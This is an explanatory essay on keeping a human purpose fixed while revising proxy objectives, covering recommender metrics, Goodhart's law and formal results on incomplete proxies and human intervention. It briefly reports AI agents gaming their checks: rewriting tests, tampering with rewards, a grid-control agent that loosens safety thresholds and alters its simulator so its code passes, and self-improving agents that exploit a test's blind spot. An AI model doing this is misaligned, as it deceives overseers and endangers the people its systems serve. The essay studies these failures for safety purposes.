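# Revising a proxy objective while keeping the human purpose fixed

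## What does it mean to fix the purpose and revise the proxy?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimise because they cannot measure or fully write down what they want. Schools use exam results as a stand-in for learning, and engineers who train AI systems use a numerical score for good work. Proxies tend to stop serving their purpose when people optimise them hard. One design pattern for handling this is to keep the human aim fixed, optimise the proxy, and revise the proxy whenever evidence shows that it no longer serves the aim.

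Suppose the owners of an article feed want readers to come away satisfied. That is the purpose, meaning what the humans want the whole process to achieve. The engineers can't measure satisfaction directly, so they rank articles by clicks. Clicks are the proxy, the measurable objective that the system optimises in place of the purpose. The program that computes a click score for each article is the evaluator, and the software that tries out rankings and keeps whatever scores highest is the optimiser. After a few months, clicks are up and the feed is full of headlines that promise more than the articles deliver. The owners ask a random sample of readers whether they were glad they read the articles, and many say no. That survey is an outside check, meaning evidence about the purpose that the optimiser never trains on or selects by. If the engineers then score articles by predicted survey answers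 instead of clicks, they have made a revision, which is a change to the proxy because an outside check contradicted it. The purpose stays fixed, since the owners still want satisfied readers.

YouTube says its engineers went through much the same sequence. They learned in 2011 that a click did not mean a viewer had watched the video, and in 2012 they added watch time to the recommendation system. Views immediately fell 20%, but YouTube kept the change. A revision will often lower the old score, so the old score is a poor way to judge whether the revision was a good idea. In a post defending the switch, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. This new assumption was also flawed, since people also stay up late watching things they later regret. The next proxy, "valued watchtime", counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars in a survey,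 and a model predicts the answers of everyone who did not fill one in.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) measures a gap of this kind. Surveys inside the video feed showed that the company's older rules for guessing viewers' interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches. A model trained on survey answers reached 63.2%, and its score now feeds into the ranking. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4% and total engagement rose 5.2%. The rise in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks because the model was trained on surveys. Meta also reports better user retention, which is less closely tied to the model's training data.

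It is harder for outsiders to tell whether satisfaction was the fixed purpose all along. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommendation system's two goals, but its post on watch time also mentioned revenue for its partners, and Fortune (2019) reported that one of two newer metrics was total time on the site. The changes of proxy are documented, but the evidence that the purpose stayed the same comes from the companies themselves.

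### The loop

Written out as a procedure, the pattern has six steps.

1. State the purpose. The people responsible for the system do this, usually in a sentence or two that leaves a good deal out. They may add detail later as they notice what they forgot. They may not swap the purpose for something easier to score.
2. Derive a proxy. Engineers, or software working for them, turn the purpose into a score and build the evaluator. Everything about the score is open here, and the purpose is closed.
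3. Optimise. The optimiser acts, and it acts hard. It changes the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its outputs (for the feed, the ranking). It may not touch the proxy, the evaluator or the records that the evaluator reads.
4. Compare the result with an outside check. People gather fresh ratings, run a laboratory test or do whatever else bears on the purpose. Policy and proxy both stay frozen meanwhile, or nobody will know which version the evidence is about.
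5. Revise the proxy or stop. The people who own the purpose decide, or software decides under rules they set. If the check contradicts the proxy, the proxy changes. If the result is good enough, or nobody can think of a better proxy, optimisation stops. They may not throw out the check because they dislike its answer.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the new proxy and new evidence. Survey answers that went into the revised score no longer count as outside.

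Step 3 is the inner loop. The outer loop is the rest of the cycle, in which somebody examines the results and revises the proxy. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this two-level structure a notation. Let $\lambda$ stand for the choice of proxy, $x$ for a candidate output, $\Psi(x,\lambda)$ for the proxy score and $\Phi(\lambda,x)$ for an external evaluation by simulation, experiment or some broader goal. The inner loop finds

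$$x^*(\lambda) \in \arg\max_x \Psi(x,\lambda),$$

and the outer loop looks for a $\lambda$ that makes $\Phi(\lambda, x^*(\lambda))$ high. The notation lets $\Phi$ depend on $\lambda$ directly. Under a fixed purpose it should not: an antibiotic kills the bacteria or fails to, whichever score led the search to it.

Software can also do the work of the outer loop. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system of language-model agents for designing molecules and materials. Scientists supply a high-level goal, one set of agents proposes scoring functions and analyses the results, and an optimiser searches for designs that score well on the current functions. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists help analyse results and choose new objectives; in "semi-pilot" mode, they comment only on the analysis; and in "autopilot" mode,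 the agents do both without them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* warns that revising objectives without human involvement creates auditing and safety problems that ordinary optimisation does not have.

The outside check is also a measurement, so it deserves more suspicion than the loop implies. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training and compares its model's predictions with them. This shows when the model predicts survey answers badly, but not when the survey itself misses the purpose. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who might say they were very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, which the company does not want to recommend.

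### Three other ways to run an optimiser

The default is to keep optimising the same proxy, which takes little effort and keeps scores comparable from year to year. This is safe only if the proxy ranks every outcome the optimiser can reach as the purpose would. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an optimiser drives whatever the proxy leaves out to its minimum. When SAGA's designers ran a version with frozen objectives, it increased predicted antibacterial activity but produced molecules that looked markedly less like usable drugs.

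Letting the system change the purpose can look like revising the proxy. Suppose the feed's software is allowed to redefine a satisfied reader as one who stays a long time. Every complaint in the survey can then be dismissed as an answer to the wrong question. Revising the proxy would mean treating those complaints as evidence that the system is failing, but changing the purpose can make them irrelevant, and then no result has to count as failure.

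People can also optimise the proxy weakly, so that its errors matter less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the intuition that finding a way to cheat a score takes more search than finding the behaviour its designers had in mind, so an agent that searches less should cheat less. The paper does not expect the method to be worthwhile, because the limit hampers good plans as well as bad ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a more favourable formal result, showing that however little information people convey about what they want, some proxy improves on the status quo, provided the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that such a proxy exists but does not identify it.

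Engineers often combine weak optimisation with revision. When they train a language model against a reward model (a model trained on human judgements to score outputs), they usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its earlier version. The penalty limits how much damage one round of training can do before somebody checks.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

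Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, originally claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The psychologist Donald Campbell's related law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should be monitoring. Campbell arguably had the idea first, as Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

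The collapse varies in severity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation does nothing for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Revising the proxy late only wastes effort under the weak law, but under the strong law every optimisation step past the turning point makes things worse.

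In machine learning the proxy is usually a reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified when it breaks the true objective's ordering by scoring a worse output above a better one. They also define a "proxy gap", the true value of an output minus its proxy score. The ordering seems the better test, because a score that adds five points to every output's true value has a gap of minus five everywhere but still ranks the outputs correctly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a division of such faults into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. For the feed, misweighting would mean giving complaints too little weight relative to clicks. An ontological error would be using clicks to represent interest, and a scope error would be scoring today's visit and ignoring whether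 the reader comes back next month.

Misspecification is a property of the reward, and reward hacking happens when a policy exploits it, raising the proxy score while lowering the true one. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles on the spot collecting points and never finishes the race. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. (A proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does is also unhackable, but it hardly counts as a proxy.) The theorem covers all possible policies, including ones that no optimiser will ever find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a proxy's hackability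 therefore doesn't determine whether the policy that training produces is good or bad. There is little hope of finding an unhackable proxy, but it still makes sense to use a hackable one while somebody keeps checking what the optimiser has found.

### Which failures a revision can repair

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four mechanisms, and a revision does not help equally with all of them.

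Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Today's most-clicked article is probably a good one that also got lucky. In the simplest model the measure is $M = G + X$, the goal plus independent noise with mean zero. If both are normally distributed, an article that scores $m$ has an expected true value of

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_X^2}\,(m-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of goal and noise. With equal variances, an article ten points above average on the proxy is on average only five points better in fact. Manheim and Garrabrant say flatly that nobody can avoid this effect. A revision can shrink the noise but never remove it. It is also the mildest of the four, since in this model the top-scoring article is still the best bet.

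Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions where the old relationship between the proxy and the purpose no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. This happens either because the designers fitted too simple a model to ordinary cases or because a different process takes over past some boundary. In both cases, designers can revise the proxy by collecting judgements under the new conditions and refitting it to them. The repair lasts until the optimiser moves beyond those conditions too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this failure is hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up, which is a good reason to repeat step 4 even after several clean results.

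Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises them without improving what students learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then yields longer answers of the same quality. Revision suits this case well, although it is hard to identify which feature is responsible. Once raters have compared long and short answers of equal substance, engineers can correct the score for length.

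Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, like the people in the (possibly apocryphal) story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. YouTube's post on watch time mentions creators who had shortened their videos to raise retention rates and others who had lengthened them to gain watch time. After a revision closes one loophole, everyone with something to gain studies the new proxy, so the repair is temporary at best. The optimiser can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) leaves out this case because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and tampering with rewards among the known exploits of AI agents. They also suspect that when evaluators and policies keep adapting to each other, their shared blind spots often persist. If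 so, many rounds of revision can all miss the same fault.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that its regressional category does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force here, because regressional error is the only kind that remains after every revision.

### The reward design problem

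The idea of holding one standard fixed while searching for a reward that serves it has a precise form in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, were interested in why animals enjoy things, such as play, that do not feed them. They set up a fixed fitness function $F$, which scores an agent's whole life, and a separate reward function $r$, which the agent learns from. For an agent $A$, a set of candidate rewards $R_A$ and a range of environments $E$, the optimal reward is

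$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[F(h)\right],$$

where $h$ is the history of the agent learning in $E$ from the reward $r$. Fitness never changes and the agent never sees it.

Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. Drinking earned nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Many beat the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty, peaking at 0.04 on a scale from minus one to one. Rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive produced agents that drank when they should have been eating. In a second experiment, food appeared inside boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening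 boxes worthwhile long before they contained food.

So a proxy can work better because it differs from the purpose. The agent has a limited lifetime in which to learn, and a reward for drinking gets it to the food sooner than a reward for eating does. The loop should therefore revise the proxy when results on the outside check are bad, not merely because the proxy and purpose differ. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), a recent descendant of this work, applies the same principle. Its outer loop rewrites the reward according to how well the trained agents do on validation tasks. Scores on separate test tasks also rose, which suggests that the outer loop was not just fitting the validation tasks.

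Singh and colleagues could compute fitness at any time, which nobody can do with reader satisfaction. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) moved the limitation from the agent to the designer. Their version of the reward design problem has four parts: a true reward $r^*$, a model of the world the designer has in mind, a set of proxy rewards to choose from, and a model of how the agent will behave under each proxy. The designer picks the proxy that should lead to high true reward in that world, but may choose wrongly. In their example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She has tested it only on grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, and the reward provides no usable information about it. They conclude that a proxy is best treated as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had considered.

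## Why does a fixed proxy fail, and when does revising it help?

The engineer in the lava example had not thought of lava. Designers also knowingly leave things out of a proxy because they can't measure them or can't put them into a formula. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this situation mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually does harm. They also proved that a human who keeps replacing the proxy can prevent this harm, though this second result depends on much stronger assumptions.

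### The model

The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each measuring an attribute that the human values. A continuous utility function $U(s)$ represents the human's purpose and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is a continuous cost function that also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$.

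The human can't change the world directly and must act through an optimiser, which the paper calls a robot. The human picks a set $\mathcal{J}$ of $J < L$ attributes and gives the robot a proxy $\tilde U(s_{\mathcal{J}})$ that depends only on those, leaving out the remaining attributes $\mathcal{K}$. The human knows only that the robot will move the world continuously through feasible states and eventually drive the proxy to its highest feasible value, or upwards without limit if there is no highest value.

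The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum. The squares of the four may total at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen:

$$U(s) = s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4, \qquad C(s) = s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2-100.$$

Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. One route the robot might take looks like this:

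| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6.32, 6.32) | 6 | 18.6 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trades raise utility. The resources an attribute uses rise with its square, so giving up a little diversity when there is a lot of it frees enough resources for a larger gain in revenue. The trades stop raising utility at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state. The robot continues past that point because the proxy can still rise from 10 to 14.1, and utility ends well below where it began. The proxy score rises the whole time, so someone who watches only the score can't tell when utility starts to fall. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, utility eventually fell below its starting point each time.

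### Why optimisation turns harmful

Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy that rises with each of its $J < L$ attributes. If the robot's path converges to a state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every } k \in \mathcal{K}.$$

Every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor at $s^*$, the state with the highest proxy score. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free resources because cost rises with every attribute, and spend them on an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy score, so $s^*$ could not have been the state with the highest score.

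This doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off, since the unmentioned attributes might hardly matter. Theorem 2 gives a condition for real damage. Call optimisation *$u$-costly* if pushing the proxy to its limit brings utility down to $u$ or lower. (If the proxy approaches its limit only intermittently, the definition requires only that utility keeps returning to such levels.) The theorem is an equivalence between two statements:

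- For every number $u$, the set $\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$ is compact.
- For every $u$, every proxy of the kind in Theorem 1 and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is a level $B$ such that optimisation is $u$-costly whenever $b_k < B$.

A compact set is closed and bounded. Here this means, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than $u$.

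Compactness leads to damage because it guarantees that, among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, lowering an unmentioned attribute frees resources that can be used to raise a mentioned one. If the floor is low enough to allow this move, the proxy score rises, so the new state must have utility below $u$. The highest feasible proxy score is therefore higher than any score compatible with utility of at least $u$, and a robot that gets close enough to it must push utility below $u$. Conversely, if the set of states with utility of at least $u$ is not compact for some $u$, then some attribute can increase or decrease without limit while utility stays at $u$ or above. One can build a proxy that rewards this change, and the robot can maximise it while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

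Compactness is an abstract condition, so the paper also gives a more familiar one that implies it. Define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Proposition 1 shows that the sets are compact if three things hold. Every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, without ever rising on the way; utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute; and the marginal cost of each attribute never falls below some positive number. Diminishing returns can produce the shrinking sensitivities, and so can rising costs. In the recommender the sensitivity of each attribute is $1/(2s_i)$, entirely because of rising costs.

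The paper describes the outcome as "unboundedly undesirable in the limit". Theorem 2 guarantees that, for any level of disaster, a low enough floor would permit it, but not that the floor is that low. In the recommender, the sum of squares makes sense as a cost only above zero, so the floors sit at zero and the damage stops at 14.1.

### How general is the failure?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation for the harm.

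It is too weak in one way. Suppose the feed starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), with much of its capacity unused and a utility of 12. The robot still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a utility of 14.1. Diversity and well-being have fallen to zero, but the human has gained overall because the floors stopped the robot before it could do more harm. Neth makes the same point with a two-attribute example.

Compactness is also too strong, because it fails for any utility function with a lower limit. Every state has at least that much utility, including states with attributes falling towards minus infinity, so the set in Theorem 2 is unbounded. Neth takes an example in which a proxy fails and passes the utility through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-U})$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The ranking of states and the robot's behaviour stay the same, with the same bad result, but compactness no longer holds.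 Since compactness can change when the same ranking is given different numbers, it can't be what causes the failure.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that proxy optimisation never settles on a best state. *Actual Balance* compares outcomes with the status quo $s_0$. It requires an unmentioned attribute $k$ that is above its floor today and whose loss nothing could make up for:

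$$U(s_0) > U(s) \quad \text{for every feasible } s \text{ with } s_k = b_k.$$

Under this condition, proxy optimisation must eventually leave the human worse off than doing nothing. In the recommender, the highest utility possible with diversity at zero is 17.3, reached by setting the other three attributes to 5.77 each. A feed that starts at a utility of 18.6 therefore satisfies Actual Balance, while one that starts at 12 doesn't. Actual Balance seems a better explanation than compactness because it depends on how good things already are and on whether the proxy leaves out something essential.

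Neth also measures the damage in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the best feasible utility minus the utility achieved with the proxy, here $20 - 14.1 = 5.9$. The *actual proxy loss* is the status quo utility minus the utility achieved with the proxy, here $18.6 - 14.1 = 4.5$. If finding and maximising the true utility would use up less than 5.9 units of utility, the designers should do that instead of using the proxy.

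These results all concern the long run, as Neth acknowledges, and don't show how long a fixed proxy works before it fails. In other formal models, a fixed proxy can work indefinitely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, $G = M + \xi$, and represents harder optimisation by conditioning on ever higher values of $M$. In the best of its four outcomes, goal and proxy stay correlated and the expected goal reaches its maximum; in the strong Goodhart case, the expected goal falls to its minimum. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the favourable outcomes require narrow conditions which real discrepancies are unlikely to meet, and that the strong case is plausibly the default.

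In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the bad outcomes happen because the cost function makes every attribute compete with every other for resources. If an attribute the proxy omits takes no resources to maintain, their argument gives no reason to expect the robot to reduce it.

### Would a more detailed proxy be enough?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, puts a lower bound on how much a fixed proxy would have to contain to avoid failing. The paper is about objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent reached them. Designers like such objectives because they can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

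In this model the designer fixes a proxy reward $\hat r$ before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns how each policy affects the probability of each outcome, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper compares the result with two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen in ignorance is useless but fairly harmless: a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. A capable agent that optimises a *reward* chosen in ignorance is much more dangerous, because it competently rearranges the world for no good reason. Let $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent optimises the best such reward. Let $V^\dagger$ be a safety threshold somewhere between the two levels of performance. If the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

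$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right).$$

The left side is how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over environments. The other factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It grows as $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ approaches zero, and is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome.

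The two factors multiply because pointing to one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it. The designer needs a list of alternatives, and if each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries. With a threshold of 0.5 and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the divergence is about 4 bits, so the proxy must carry at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. The paper reaches its alarming conclusion with much larger inputs. For a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of them. These figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

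It also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable, and that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about the others. Real agents generalise better than that. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within known groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. The paper argues that this helps little, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

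The paper illustrates the danger with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The paper acknowledges that designers could patch either trick once they noticed it, but there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

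The same researchers later changed their definition of catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* the upper reference point is the baseline value $V^\emptyset$, what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, the value of a very simply described course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as blocks scattered at random through a Minecraft world. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

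$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset .$$

In the paper's grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the situation's value. The reasoning resembles Neth's Actual Balance. People have already spent a long time improving the world, so an optimiser that ignores part of what they care about can destroy a lot of value.

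The information bound applies only to a proxy fixed in advance. Much of the information is needed because the designer of such a proxy has to provide for a vast number of outcomes that the agent will never be able to bring about. Someone who can wait to see what the agent is able to do needs to judge only the outcomes it can bring about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists feedback during operation and questions from the agent among the ways continual updating could reduce the information needed, but it leaves open whether updating would avert catastrophe. Each round of revision would also need a proxy that helps under limited optimisation, as in the paper's Goldilocks' Law.

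### Letting the human step in

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to let the human revise the proxy. At regular intervals of length $\delta$, the human reviews everything that has happened so far and either keeps the current proxy, sends a new one, or switches the robot off. Unless it is switched off, the robot pursues the current proxy until the next review. The original model is the special case in which the human always keeps the current proxy.

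Without further assumptions, this guarantees no gain. Proposition 3 shows that in the worst case, the human can do no better than switch the robot off at once, for a gain of zero. The proof uses a robot that raises an attribute included in the proxy at a tiny rate $\varepsilon$ while destroying an omitted one at the enormous rate $1/\varepsilon$. The proxy score rises, but for a small enough $\varepsilon$, utility falls before the human first gets to look, however short the interval. The recommender, for example, would wipe out content diversity for almost no extra revenue.

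The paper therefore assumes that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. Formally, it may move to a state only if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one closer. An efficient robot can still sacrifice diversity, but it has to use the resources this frees to increase revenue or engagement.

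Sensitivity then indicates which sacrifices are worthwhile. If the mentioned attributes yield more utility per unit of resource than the unmentioned ones, moving resources towards them is a gain. Theorem 3 makes this precise for smooth functions with concave $U$ and convex $C$. Let $\mathcal{J}$ be the $J$ attributes with strictly the largest sensitivities at the current state $s^{(0)}$, and set

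$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal{J}}) = U(s_{\mathcal{J}}, s^{(0)}_{\mathcal{K}}),$$

the true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their present values. Then there is a neighbourhood of $s^{(0)}$ in which every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises utility. In the proof, the gain from a move grows in proportion to its size, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of its size. For small enough moves the gain wins.

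At the recommender's starting point, (2, 4, 6.32, 6.32), the sensitivities are 0.25, 0.125, 0.08 and 0.08. Revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities, so the designers were right to choose them as the original proxy. At (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) the order has reversed, with sensitivities of 0.083 for revenue and engagement and 0.134 for diversity and well-being. If the human now switches the proxy to diversity and well-being, the robot can raise utility from 19.5 back to 20.

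But the new proxy is as incomplete as the old one. If nobody intervenes, the robot continues past (5, 5, 5, 5) to (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), where utility is back to 19.5, and then to (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), where utility falls to 14.1. The swap helps only if somebody is ready to intervene again.

Proposition 4 turns this into a limit on the robot's speed. A robot moving slower than $\varepsilon$ covers a distance of at most $\varepsilon\delta$ in the time $\delta$ between two looks. If every point within that distance lies inside Theorem 3's neighbourhood, the human is sure to gain from each interval in which the proxy rises. For the recommender, the safe distance can be calculated exactly. When two attributes are at $x$ and the neglected two are at a lower value $y$, with all resources in use, any efficient move towards the neglected pair is an improvement if it is shorter than $\sqrt{2}\,(x-y)$.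 This distance is 3.2 units at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) but only 0.28 at (5.1, 5.1, 4.9, 4.9), so as the feed approaches the optimum the human must look more often, slow the robot down or switch it off. Switching it off at the second point gives up at most 0.01 in utility.

This procedure can also stall early. Suppose the feed reaches (4, 4, 4, 7.21), where utility is 19.2. Well-being is plentiful and the other three attributes are equally scarce. The proxy has room for only two attributes, and no pair has strictly the largest sensitivities, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the human mentions revenue and engagement, the robot may take the resources from diversity, which would lower utility.

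A robot that leaves the unmentioned attributes alone doesn't have this problem. Proposition 2 points out that if they never move, the frozen-attribute proxy *equals* true utility, so overoptimisation is impossible. Used only once, this is safe but limited: from the original starting point, with diversity and well-being frozen, the robot can raise utility only from 18.6 to 19.0. Proposition 5 combines the freeze with revision. In each round the human mentions the most and the least sensitive attribute, the robot trades one against the other, and everything else stays put. From (4, 4, 4, 7.21), three rounds are enough:

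1. Trading well-being for revenue gives (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83), with utility 19.7.
2. Trading revenue for engagement gives (5, 5, 4, 5.83), with utility 19.8.
3. Trading well-being for diversity gives (5, 5, 5, 5), with utility 20.

The process converges to the optimum in general, and the paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), sets out why. It can come to rest at a state $s^*$ only if all sensitivities there equal the same number $\alpha$ and no resources are left over, since otherwise another trade would help. For any other feasible state $s'$, concavity of $U$ and convexity of $C$ then give

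$$U(s')-U(s^*) \le \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}(s'_i-s^*_i) = \alpha\sum_i \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}(s'_i-s^*_i) \le \alpha\,[C(s')-C(s^*)] \le 0,$$

with the derivatives taken at $s^*$. No feasible state is better.

### What the human has to know and do

In this model, the human can write down only $J$ of the $L$ attributes but sees all of them at every interval. Neth finds this odd, because people who could measure every attribute would hardly need proxies. A partial answer is that a robot testing millions of rankings needs a score for each one, whereas the human needs only an occasional look, and a slow, expensive study of community well-being might be affordable twice a year. Such a study is enough for the human to notice that something has gone wrong, but not to apply the remedy in Theorem 3. Changing the proxy to diversity and well-being means giving the robot a score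 for well-being, which the designers left out because they couldn't score it. When the missing attribute is of this kind, the human may only be able to stop the robot or hold the attribute still. Holding unmentioned attributes still is also hard, since they may be numerous and partly unknown.

The occasional check may also miss something. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that propose changes to themselves, with an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each change after a test of limited length. They construct a chain of changes in which every accepted change raises the test score and lowers the true score. If the check has a fixed blind spot, an agent can pass any number of rounds while steadily getting worse. In the recommender, the blind spot would be a fifth attribute that neither the robot nor the human looks at.

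The human must also know the sensitivities, and Neth objects that measuring them amounts to measuring true utility. The requirement is a little milder than that for choosing *which* attributes to mention, since a ranking is enough. People may be able to tell that the feed now needs diversity more than revenue without putting numbers on either. But the proxy in Theorem 3 also needs the right trade-offs among the attributes it mentions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that feedback can supply these trade-offs when the true value of a course of action is a weighted sum of known features and only the weights are unknown. In that case, the cumulative regret of the paper's repair method (its total shortfall compared with the best policy) grows with the square root of the number of rounds $T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.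 The result does not cover a designer who has left out a relevant feature.

Neth also objects that the convergence result relies on compactness and so excludes bounded utility functions. This problem looks repairable, because the proof of Theorem 3 is local and never uses compactness, and Proposition 5 needs it mainly to ensure that a best state exists. Passing utility through a sigmoid multiplies all the sensitivities at a given state by the same positive number, so the human would choose the same attributes as before.

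Neth's own proposal, "chill optimization", requires much less knowledge. The human builds the best proxy available, lets the robot run, stops it when things start getting worse, then looks for a better proxy and repeats. This requires only a sense of whether utility is rising or falling, and it resembles the early stopping recommended for reinforcement learning in a geometric account of Goodhart's law. It isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum, or even to improve on the starting point, since the first proxy may do harm from the first step. It can also be hard to tell whether the proxy is making things better or worse. If readers leave the feed, the new ranking may have driven them away, or a competitor may have launched that month. If the competitor was the cause, the human might abandon a proxy that was working.

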